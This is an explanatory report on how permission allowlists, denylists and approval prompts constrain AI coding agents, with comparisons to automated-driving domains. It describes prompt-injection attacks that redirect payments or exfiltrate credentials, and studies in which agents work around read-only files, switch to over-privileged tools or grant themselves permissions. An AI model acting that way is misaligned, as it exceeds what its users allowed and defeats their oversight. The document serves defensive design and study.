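The defaults for reading files are looser than those for writing them. Cursor lets its agent read files outside the project without approval, though users have been able to change this since October 2026. OpenAI lets Codex users keep a denylist for secrets, naming files or patterns that the agent may not read. Claude Code's auto mode normally permits reading `.env`, so the deny rule in the example is needed to block it. These defaults make sense for preventing damage to files, since reading a file doesn't change it. They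 protect secrets less well, because an agent that has read a password can later reveal it through any channel that remains open.

### Permission tiers

A company with many agents can sort them into roles rather than write a separate list for each. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes a system with five tiers, each with its own allowlist of tools:

| Tier | Intended work | File access | Shell |
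|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing code | Read and search | No |
| Scribe | Writing documents | Read, and write within declared folders | No |
| Operations | Version control and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| Specialist | Programming and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

If somebody mistakenly gives a scribe agent shell access, the software reports an error when it installs or converts the agent's definition, so the agent never starts. The software also checks the paths a scribe asks to write to. It first simplifies the path, then confirms that it begins with a declared folder and rejects any remaining `..`, which means "move up a level". Without this check, an agent with access to `docs/` could write to `secrets` by requesting the path `docs/../secrets`.

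A denylist applies to every tier, including the orchestrator. Its patterns come from known attacks on software suppliers. For example, it blocks commands that download a script and immediately run it, and changes to the folder of scripts that `git` runs automatically. The orchestrator can use any tool and is limited only by this denylist, so its definition is permissive, while those of the lower tiers are restrictive. The orchestrator is also the most powerful agent, and its safety depends most on the denylist's author having thought of every dangerous command.

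The shell also weakens the distinction between the upper tiers. It lets an agent write files through thousands of programs, rather than only through a tool that checks the path. The sharpest boundary in the table is therefore between the scribe and the operations agent.

When Madatha tested the system with deliberate violations, it rejected all 15 agent definitions that claimed too many tools, and all 20 sample commands and paths triggered the denylist. Madatha stresses that these tests only confirm that the checks recognise inputs written to trigger them, and don't measure how the system performs in use. Enforcement of the tiers also depends on the product that runs the agent. Claude Code enforces a list of tools when a session starts, but Madatha found little or no enforcement of such lists in several other products, including Codex, which relies mainly on its sandbox for protection.

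Few projects write agent permissions into their shared files. Madatha examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents in public GitHub repositories and found explicit permissions in only 31, about 0.5%. In the same set of repositories, 33% of the files that automate building and testing software contained explicit permissions. Madatha calls the 0.5% figure indicative, because agents' configuration files have no standard format for permissions and the search program may have missed some.

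This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that half of its command-line users have written an allow rule. Claude Code saves a user's standing approvals for shell commands in a personal settings file, which programmers normally keep out of the shared repository. The figures suggest that individuals often write permissions to avoid prompts, while teams seldom agree on a common list. A new team member would then start with little more than the product's defaults.

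### Websites and network addresses

An owner can list an agent's tools, and perhaps the commands it uses most, but nobody can list every useful website. An agent may also send private data to a website, or read text there with instructions to do something its user never asked for, an attack known as prompt injection. A list of sites limits both risks only roughly, because it controls which sites the agent contacts but not what information they exchange.

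Package downloads are the easiest case for an allowlist, because most programmers get their packages from the same few sources. By default, Cursor's sandbox blocks network access except to sites on the user's own list and a built-in list of about 100 entries. The built-in list covers common package managers and language tools, including the main sources for JavaScript, Python and Rust packages. The agent may still reach an unlisted site, because if a command fails due to the sandbox, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox with the classifier's approval.

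Some entries on Cursor's allowlist are broad, such as `github.com`, where anyone can publish code, and every subdomain of `googleapis.com`. These entries permit far more than packages, and the agent can also reach anything people later upload there. But a narrower list would be hard to use, because programmers install software from GitHub.

OpenAI avoids much of the problem in the cloud version of Codex by separating the work into two phases. In the first, setup commands can use the network to install packages the user specified. Codex then removes any stored secrets and starts the agent, which has no network access unless the user turns it on. This works well if the user knows in advance which packages the task needs, but an agent that finds it needs another one partway through can't download it without network access.

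When users turn on network access, Codex can apply a list of allowed and denied domains, and a denial always overrides a permission. An empty list allows no outside sites. A user may write `*` to allow every public site that the list does not deny, which makes a restrictive list permissive. OpenAI advises users to treat this as broad access and to prefer narrower rules.

The way an entry is written also affects which domains it covers. In both Codex and Claude Code, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com`. In Claude Code, `example.*` matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`. Anthropic's reason is that a wildcard at the end should not match domains an attacker could register. This precaution helps only partly, because an attacker may be able to buy `example` with another ending that the rule still matches.

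Blocking a category of sites takes less work than blocking each site individually, as long as someone can tell which sites belong to it. Codex blocks addresses on the user's own computer or private network, a category with a clear technical boundary. An outside site's harmless-looking name can point to a private address, so Codex looks up the address before connecting and blocks it if it is private, even if the name is on the allowlist. An attacker can still change the address after the check, a trick known as DNS rebinding, and OpenAI says the check reduces this risk without eliminating it.

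Categories based on a site's content are less clear. If a browser agent must avoid banks, someone has to decide whether a payment app or a shop that offers credit counts as one, and keep those decisions up to date. Category lists are denylists with broad entries, so they block a new site only once it has been classified.

Anthropic's auto mode instead mostly classifies what the agent is about to do. When Claude controls the Chrome browser, the classifier blocks actions that could send a page's content, cookies or login details to another site. It permits visits to trusted internal sites and to addresses the user has named. It also blocks the agent from posting a link to a public service for sharing text or diagrams if the address itself contains the data, unless the user named the service. These rules are meant to stop information from leaving the user's control, and can apply to a site that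 isn't on any list. Cursor has a simpler setting called Browser Protection, which stops its agent from using browser tools without approval.

The remaining method is to grant permission site by site as the agent needs it. In Manual mode, a Claude Code user who approves a site can choose not to be asked about it again, and Claude Code then saves a rule allowing that domain throughout the project. Anthropic offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. The list grows as the agent works, so nobody has to predict which sites it will need. But nothing prompts the user to remove a site after the task is over, so it can stay on the list unnoticed, as an old program can on an allowlist.

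OpenAI's network policy for its own staff allows the destinations it expects Codex to use, blocks those it does not want Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI says this lets Codex complete common tasks without broad network access. In the terms used for driving domains, OpenAI has listed both what is inside the domain and what is outside it, and made "ask" the default for the rest.

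| Method | Example | Maker's stated purpose | Unlisted site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain allowlist | Cursor's sandbox | Access to common package managers and language tools | Blocked in the sandbox |
| Network only during setup | Codex in the cloud | Installing the packages the user specified | Out of reach once the agent starts |
| Blocked category | Private addresses in Codex | Less risk from names that lead to private machines | Depends on the domain list |
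| Approval site by site | OpenAI's internal policy | Common tasks without broad access | A person or reviewer decides |

Claude Code's auto mode can narrow the permission further when a shell command runs in the sandbox. The agent lists the sites the command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command finishes. This avoids a list of allowed sites that keeps growing, but it relies on the classifier's judgment every time.

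By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live content. An attacker's new page can't reach the agent through this search until OpenAI has indexed it. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted, because a page may have contained hostile instructions when OpenAI indexed it.

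## How do agent denylists and allowlists fail?

A denylist fails when its author overlooks a way the agent can cause harm. An allowlist fails when it omits a tool the task needs or permits one that can do more than the task requires. In tests published in 2026, allowlists stopped most attacks that required an additional tool, but at most about a third of attacks that misused tools the task needed.

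Let *W* be the set of all actions that produce a particular harmful effect, such as deleting a customer database. A denylist *E* prevents the effect only if it covers every action in *W* (*W* ⊆ *E*). An allowlist *I* prevents it only if it contains none of them (*W* ∩ *I* = ∅). Whoever writes a denylist therefore has to know every way of causing the effect, including through programs they have never used, whereas whoever writes an allowlist only has to know what the permitted tools can do. That is still hard if the allowlist permits a shell, which can do almost anything.

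### Forbidden names and forbidden effects

A command rule compares text, but differently written commands can have the same effect. Anthropic warns that a deny rule in Claude Code covers the form of a command that the agent usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Researchers have found ways around one coding tool's command allowlist and denylist, and its maker withdrew the denylist.

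*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a denylist that grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks while protecting the same two locations. Roy works on fluid simulations and wanted to stop a coding agent from reading files that contain unpublished or licensed models.

| Version | Rules | Different commands named | New commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | |
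| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The fourth revision closed a different kind of gap, so the last column doesn't show that the list was nearly complete. The list had blocked fifteen commands on a protected folder but not on a protected file. Each rule names one command and one target, so Roy couldn't write one rule to cover both. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of targets, which prevents this mistake but doesn't add commands that nobody has thought of.

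Long lists are also hard to complete and to check. If someone writing a list has an independent 99% chance of remembering each of 145 commands, the chance of remembering all of them is 0.99¹⁴⁵, or about 23%. Roy adds that no one can check a denylist this long by reading it.

Even a complete list of commands would not have expressed the rule Roy wanted. The compiler can safely read the protected files, and has to in order to build the program, but the agent must not see their contents because they could end up in a transcript that leaves the machine. Claude Code's rules can specify a command or a path, but not which program will use the files' contents.

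A denylist can also wrongly block permitted actions when an agent combines them with a forbidden one in a single command. Roy found 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary work. In 54 of them, the agent had joined several commands, and Claude Code refused them all although only one contained something forbidden. For example, a rule against deletion stopped an agent from configuring and compiling a program because the same command would first have deleted an old build folder. Roy warns that these counts can't be used to estimate a rate. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files.

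### New tools on a connected server

Suppose a company connects its agent to a calendar server and denies the tool called `delete_event`. The server's owner later adds `delete_calendar`. If unlisted tools may run, the agent can use the new one immediately. In the notation for driving domains, the set of permitted tools has grown by *N*, although the denylist hasn't changed. Unlike in the driving case, someone outside the company decides what *N* contains and when it is added.

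An allowlist has the same weakness if it permits the whole server. Anthropic gives the example of a narrower rule, which allows any GitHub server tool whose name begins with `get_`. This rule would block a new tool for deleting projects, but it would allow any new tool with that prefix, and the server's owner chooses the names.

Renaming a tool can also disable a deny rule. Claude Code warns the user at startup if a deny rule names a tool it doesn't recognise, which helps catch typos, but it skips this check for names that contain an underscore, including those of all MCP tools. If the calendar server's owner renames `delete_event` to `remove_event`, a deny rule for `delete_event` will match nothing and the user will get no warning. An allow rule for a renamed tool also stops matching, but someone is likely to notice because the agent then needs approval to use the tool.

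### Agents that try another route

An agent may look for an action that its list omits simply to finish the job. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway. Another model then played the user and supplied the results of the agent's tool calls. The agent had to edit a file, but the edit failed because the file was read-only. Three recent coding models tried another way to make the change in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

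The models may have taken the error for a fault they were supposed to fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still tried another way in 13 sessions. This suggests that misunderstanding caused most of the behaviour and that refusals should include a reason, but it also shows that a written rule is not enough for every model. The computer was simulated, and a model from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the results. A human reviewer agreed with that model, though, in all eight file-permission cases the reviewer could decide.

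A failed tool call can also push an agent towards more powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could all complete the task, three with limited powers and three with more than the task needed. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, and can either submit a normal personnel form or write directly to the company's database. The researchers made some calls to the limited tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

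Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool too early in over 30% of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while three models, including GPT-5.2, stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in another 48 after one or two limited tools had failed. An allowlist that contains both the personnel form and the database tool doesn't make the agent prefer the form.

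Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description with its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10. These privilege notes reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas notes about response times did not reduce it. In the best case, combining the privilege notes with an instruction to use the least powerful tool raised the share of scenarios completed without an unnecessarily powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such notes can complement enforcement but can't replace it.

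A denylist is less reliable than its coverage suggests when an agent responds to each refusal by trying a different command. Like an attacker, the agent may eventually reach a command the list omits, even though it has no harmful intent.

### What an allowlist entry permits

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named on a bill. The agent needs to read the bill and call a tool named `send_money`, so its allowlist permits both. The agent then reads a message from an attacker that tells it to pay a different account. It calls the same tool with the same amount but a different recipient. A list of tool names permits this payment because it doesn't restrict who receives the money.

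ToolFence, a system for authorising tool calls, also records which values each argument may have and where they must come from. In this case, the recipient must come from the bill, the amount must be $100, and the agent may pay only once.

| Proposed payment | Allowlist of tool names | Rule for recipient, amount and number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to the recipient on the bill | Allow | Allow |
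| $100 to another account | Allow | Refuse |
| $5,000 to the recipient on the bill | Allow | Refuse |
| A second $100 to the recipient on the bill | Allow | Refuse |

Li and colleagues tested these checks on 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones. Checking the tool alone stopped 31 of the unauthorised calls. Checking the source of each value stopped another 23, checking that the call came at the right stage of the task stopped 113 more, and limiting the number of uses stopped a further 113. None of the checks rejected a legitimate call. Each check caught calls the others missed, but the proportions don't show how common each problem is, because the researchers deliberately added repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage.

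The remaining five calls all came from one task, in which the user's request included the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The payment matched the request, so no rule based on the request could have stopped it.

Sometimes the right value for a rule isn't known until the agent is running. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to refund whoever sent the user money last week. The agent has to read the transaction history to find the recipient and amount. An allowlist that permits `list_transactions` and `send_money` would allow a payment of any size to anyone. The paper's system, also called Sapien, can require the agent to read the history first, and can restrict the payment to a sender and an amount that appear in it.

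Broad permissions cause similar problems in other tools. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that limits an agent's add-on skills to the permissions they declare. An email skill can't send mail without permission to contact outside services. In one test, hostile instructions told the agent to forward the entire inbox, and the system couldn't stop it because forwarding used the same permissions as ordinary sending. The system also couldn't stop an attack that changed the wording of a document, because the skill had permission to edit documents.

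A permitted website can carry hostile instructions or receive private data, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code's network filter checks only which domain a program contacts. Docker's *Policies* advises users to allow only domains they trust with their data, which is a much stricter test than usefulness. Many code hosts would fail that test, but Docker's "Balanced" policy already allows code hosts because agents need them.

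Some sites are risky even if the agent only reads them. Sapien often leaves reading tools unrestricted because the agent may need unanticipated pages. On one benchmark, unrestricted reading tools accounted for 16.1% of the attacks Sapien failed to stop, including one that aimed only to make the agent visit a particular address. Tiffany and colleagues point out that tighter limits would block these attacks but might prevent the agent from completing tasks.

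### Lists that grow until they restrict little

When an allowlist is too narrow, its user has a reason to widen it. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a Claude Code user explains that narrow rules caused repeated interruptions, even over harmless commands such as reading logs. The user replaced those rules with permission to read, write and edit any file, run any shell command and visit any website. Only three deny rules remained, all against deleting large parts of the disk.

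This configuration used `dontAsk` mode, which blocks actions that would need approval. It was nominally restrictive, but its allow rules were so broad that it worked like a denylist with three items. The user later observed that its three deletion rules do nothing to protect a cloud account, a database or a messaging service. This is only one person's experience, but it fits Anthropic's finding that many users' allow rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python.

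Lists can also widen without a deliberate decision of this kind. If a user approves a chain of commands and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code can save up to five new rules at once. These rules apply to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue that this problem is hard to avoid with fixed, handwritten policies, because an agent's plans change as it learns new facts. They add that people tend not to adopt burdensome security measures, or disable them. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same concern when they asked for protection that people would routinely use correctly.

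People may not maintain the remaining rules either. Madatha found that 58% of agent configuration files in public repositories had only one recorded version, so nobody had revised them. About 10% were exact copies of files in independent repositories. Many of the files may have been too new to need revision, and very few contained permissions. But a project that copies a denylist gets rules written for another project's tools, and it won't receive later corrections.

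### How many attacks tool restrictions stop

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with several other defences, including a tool filter, which limits the agent to the tools its task appears to need. They used four sets of tests, each with a different type of attack. The results below are for the model Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark | How the attack reaches the agent | Attacks that succeed without and with the filter | Ordinary tasks completed without and with the filter |
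|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in material it reads | 21.2% → 1.5% | 66.3% → 48.3% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% → 10.1% | 67.2% → 49.2% |
| ASB | Tool results and the agent's memory | 40.2% → 15.2% | 71.5% → 50.1% |
| AgentLAB | Text spread over a long task | 76.3% → 40.4% | 62.4% → 45.3% |

The filter prevented 93% of the otherwise successful attacks on AgentDojo, but only 47% on AgentLAB. Its effect on ordinary tasks varied much less. On every benchmark, it caused the agent to fail between 27% and 30% of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have completed.

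AgentDojo is an easy test for tool lists because few of its attacks misuse a tool that the task needs. Li and colleagues count 524 combinations of task and attack in which the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't, and 85 in which it uses the same tool with different arguments. The filter was noticeably weaker against those 85, as the payment example suggests.

Tiffany and colleagues tested this weakness more directly. For each task, a model read the user's request and wrote a list of permitted tools. The researchers then assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the list still allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They used AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks involving 32 applications and more than 600 tools. For Toolathlon, they wrote attacks that misuse the task's own tools and data, such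 as changing a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation.

| Tests | Attacks | Stopped by a tool allowlist | Stopped by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The figures for Toolathlon are low largely because of the choice of attacks, since a list of tool names can't stop an attack that needs only permitted tools. The results don't measure the share of real attacks an allowlist would stop. That share depends on how often attackers can reach their goals with the tools a task already needs, and an attacker who knows about the list has good reason to try using only those tools.

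These percentages also describe the worst case, because agents resist many attacks on their own. In the tests by Li and colleagues, almost 79% of the AgentDojo attacks failed against Qwen3-max without extra defences. But Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool that could run any Python code before they started, and Sapien had to restrict the shell to particular commands. An allowlist that included an unrestricted shell would probably stop even fewer attacks.

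More detailed rules also miss some attacks. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien missed depended on the meaning of text, such as false information in a report the user requested. A rule can check that the agent writes to the right file, but not whether the report is true. Sapien can use another model to check the contents, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool that model.

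None of these benchmark comparisons included a denylist. Most measurements of denylists either count rules and refusals, like Roy's, or test whether known bad commands trigger the rules written for them, like Madatha's. They don't show how many unforeseen actions a denylist would miss.

### How many tasks fail

The two studies differ on how much an allowlist reduces task completion. With the tool filter, Qwen3-max's completion rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks fell by 18 percentage points. In the tests by Tiffany and colleagues, agents with an allowlist completed at most two fewer of the 97 tasks. Those tests used different and mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and these models may have been better at predicting which tools they would need. The methods for writing the lists also differed, so the models may not explain the whole gap.

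Longer tasks made the lists less accurate. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, agents with an allowlist completed fewer tasks than unrestricted agents for at least three of the four models. Tiffany and colleagues say this is partly because the model that writes the list must either permit a sensitive tool for every purpose or withhold it completely, and it often withholds it.

In one AgentDojo task, a user asked an agent to carry out the items on an emailed to-do list. The allowlist excluded the email-sending tool because the request didn't mention sending email, but one item required a reply, so the agent failed. Sapien postponed the decision until the agent had read the list, and then permitted a reply only to the list's sender.

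ToolFence also lets a reviewing model add missing permissions during a task. When Li and colleagues removed this feature in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 5.1% to 4.8%. When they instead removed the checks on arguments, the attack success rate rose to 24.0% and task completion hardly improved. In this test, keeping the permission list fixed during a task prevented much more useful work than checking arguments did.

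Users may not easily find out which entry is missing from an allowlist. On Toolathlon, agents that lacked a tool they thought they needed sometimes kept retrying, up to a limit of 200 attempts. But on AgentDojo, agents could see the allowlist and usually didn't attempt calls it would block, so it blocked only one call in 388 runs. An administrator who looked only at blocked calls would see almost no sign of a problem, even if the allowlist had made some tasks fail.

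A simple allowlist added little time. The average Toolathlon task took 548 seconds without restrictions, 577 with an allowlist and 679 with Sapien. Sapien's extra 24% came mainly from writing its more detailed rules, which took up most of the total time on short tasks.

### Comparison with driving domains

The errors in agent denylists and allowlists resemble those in driving domains, but agents and attackers, unlike hail, respond to the list. Each exclusion added to a permissive driving domain brings it closer to covering the real hazards, unless the roads or the weather change. But when an owner blocks one command, a persistent agent may try another.

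An agent's errors can also be harder to notice than a car's. Construction workers can see a car enter their closed lane, but the owner of a private file may never learn that an agent sent it to a permitted website. When a system wrongly refuses to act, the error is usually easier to tolerate in software because an unfinished task can often wait, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

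The table separates an allowlist's missing entries from its broad ones because they produce opposite errors.

| List | Cause | Error | Who notices | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: denylist | The author overlooked a way to cause the effect, or a server gained a tool | Wrongful admission | Perhaps nobody until the damage appears | Limit the effect with a sandbox, and review new tools |
| Driving: permissive domain | The author overlooked a condition, or the taxonomy gained one | Wrongful admission | The operator or other road users, often after an incident | Exclude the condition, or the places where it may occur |
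| Agent: allowlist with a broad entry | A permitted tool or site can do more than the task needs | Wrongful admission | The person who loses money or data, if anyone | Limit recipients, amounts, destinations and number of uses |
| Driving: restrictive domain with a broad entry | An entry such as "all rain" includes conditions nobody tested | Wrongful admission | The operator or other road users, often after an incident | Replace the entry with limits the vehicle can measure |
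| Agent: allowlist with a missing entry | The task needs a tool that nobody listed | Wrongful refusal | The user, when the task fails | Add the tool, with limits on how the agent may use it |
| Driving: restrictive domain with a missing entry | The vehicle meets a safe condition that nobody listed | Wrongful refusal | Passengers and nearby drivers, when the vehicle stops | Test the condition, then add it |

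## What should happen when no rule mentions the situation?

Refusing an unlisted action is safe only if the system can stop safely. Standards for automated driving therefore require a fallback, usually a manoeuvre that ends in a controlled stop. An AI agent can often pause more safely than a car, and it can look for another method or ask a person. Many agents ask, but Anthropic's measurements suggest that people who see many requests approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones.

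### The minimal risk condition

SAE's J3016 defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is what the vehicle does to get there, such as slowing down and pulling onto the shoulder. In ISO 34503, the automated driving system itself triggers and carries out this manoeuvre.

When a vehicle reaches the border of its domain, ISO 34503 requires it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive, as Brettin and colleagues explain. An empty robotaxi needs the manoeuvre because nobody is on board to take over. SAE also allows an automated driving system to keep driving briefly after a sudden change, such as bad weather or obscured lane markings.

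A fallback can only begin once the vehicle detects that it has left its domain. ISO 34503 does not set requirements for monitoring the conditions in a domain definition, so developers have to work out how to detect a departure. The standard does stress testing vehicles in scenarios outside their domains. Such a test could show whether the park shuttle stops in hail.

A minimal risk condition can still be dangerous, and Brettin and colleagues distinguish it from a *safe state*, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A car standing in a motorway lane is stable and stopped, but may still be in unreasonable danger. Braking hard to stop there adds to the danger, because a car following at 100 km/h travels about 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds its driver might need to react. Brettin and colleagues therefore don't count braking as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle doesn't respond to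 its surroundings.

One proposal is that a remotely driven vehicle's domain should include only conditions in which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without its connection. A remote operator could then guide a car through a construction site only if the car could stop safely there by itself. If *S* is the set of situations the system can handle and *F* is the set from which it can stop safely, the domain *D* should satisfy *D* ⊆ *S* ∩ *F*. A condition may therefore be outside the domain even if the vehicle can normally drive in it.

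### Responses to a refused action

After refusing an action, an agent's runtime can let the agent continue with something else, stop the task, ask a person, or request a wider permission. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe an access control system that offers several of these responses. AC4A checks each request against the permissions the user has granted for resources such as calendar entries. Sharma and Grossman expect refusals in normal operation, since the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options. The user chooses one of four modes for handling them:

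| Mode | After a refusal | Who grants a wider permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission | The user |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the resource, or asks how to proceed | Nobody, unless the user steps in |
| Infer | A language model drafts the missing permission and waits for approval | The user |
| YOLO ("you only live once") | A language model drafts the permission and activates it, and the agent tries again | The model |

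AC4A can also work out which permission is missing. Suppose an agent needs to read a calendar from 1 January to 15 February 2026, but has permission only for January. AC4A subtracts the permission the agent has from the permission it needs, and shows the user the missing 15 days in February. If the calendar application defines permissions by month, AC4A shows all of February instead, and the user has to grant 13 days that the agent doesn't need.

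Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure modes when users write the permissions themselves. They warn that prompt injection could manipulate the model that writes permissions in the other two modes. They write that YOLO "is not secure at all" beyond keeping a log, and recommend it only when a log is enough or for experiments that measure how often an agent could have continued without help.

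YOLO mode conflicts with AC4A's own assumptions. AC4A treats the agent and its language model as untrusted and the permissions as trusted, but in YOLO mode the untrusted model writes the permissions. For example, a user might ask an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent might try to make room by deleting other events. AC4A would block this because the agent has no permission to change events. In YOLO mode, the model could grant that permission, and the agent could then delete the events.

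The modes apply only when AC4A refuses something, and it doesn't refuse everything unlisted. If a web page's configuration doesn't list an element, the agent can see and use it without permission. Sharma and Grossman find this practical because most elements, such as headings and logos, contain nothing that needs protection. For unlisted API calls, they suggest requiring a broad permission, which would block most agents.

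Claude Code's auto mode normally lets the agent continue after a refusal. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, says the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. This makes the classifier's mistakes less disruptive. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors were independent and every block ended the task, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless calls would fail because of a wrongful block.

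### Stopping in the middle of a task

After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed. An unattended run has no user to ask, so Claude Code ends the process instead. This prevents further damage but leaves any unfinished work as it is.

Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes attempts to run migrations on a production database, the one a live service depends on. A migration changes how a database organises its data. Suppose an agent has to move a shop's customer addresses to a new table. It takes the shop offline, copies the addresses, switches the shop's software to the new table, deletes the old table, and brings the shop back online. The safest response to a refusal depends on which step the runtime refuses:

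| Refused step | If the agent stops at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the shop offline | The shop keeps running | Stop and report the refusal |
| Copying the addresses | The shop stays offline | Keep the old table in use and bring the shop back online |
| Switching to the new table | The shop stays offline | Keep the old table in use and bring the shop back online |
| Deleting the old table | The shop stays offline | Leave the old table and bring the shop back online |
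| Bringing the shop back online | The shop stays offline | Ask a person urgently |

Stopping immediately is safe only at the first step. If the runtime refuses the copying step, continuing with the rest of the plan is also dangerous, because the agent would switch the shop to an empty table and delete the only complete one.

Many databases let a program group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent copies the addresses in a transaction and stops partway, the database can undo the partial copy. But it cannot bring the shop's website back online or recall an email the agent has already sent to customers.

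For an agent, a minimal risk condition could be a state in which it could stop permanently without harm resulting. An agent should start a task only if it can reach such a state from every step, by analogy with the rule that Brettin and colleagues propose for vehicles. Its owner would need to check in advance that its permissions cover undoing the work as well as doing it.

Narrow permissions can prevent an agent from undoing a partly finished task. AC4A lets an application separate permission to create items from permission to change or delete them. An agent that can only create calendar events might add ten meetings for a conference, fail to add the eleventh, and be unable to remove the first ten. Permission to delete only the events it created during the task would let it remove them while still protecting the user's existing events.

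### How carefully people answer

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is one of two figures from Anthropic. *How we contain Claude across products* gives the other, roughly 93%, and adds that users began to tire of the prompts within weeks. The figures may differ because they cover different periods or groups of users.

If 97% of requests are safe, a careful user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. But people may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

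Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

The classifier blocked all but six of the commands that testers refused, along with 800 that testers approved. In this experiment, requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone.

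The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

The classifier's 89% may not carry over to ordinary work, where dangerous actions can be less obvious. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It often identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

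Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different work.

Frequent prompts weaken the check partly because approval is nearly always the right answer. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous and a programmer answers 100 a day. On average, the programmer will see one dangerous request every five working days. A programmer who approves every request without reading it will be right 99.8% of the time, and may not notice a mistake until much later.

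Prompts also give people a reason to turn the check off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode, which changes the default for most unlisted actions from "ask" to "allow".

Some people cannot judge a request for approval even when they read it carefully. Most Claude Code users are programmers and can understand a shell command. Anthropic doesn't expect the same of people who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Anthropic runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only the folders the user selects, so users don't have to judge individual commands.

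A person may also be deceived before the agent starts. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send cloud login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's files and network access would reliably have stopped this attack, because the instructions came from the user.

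### Asking less often

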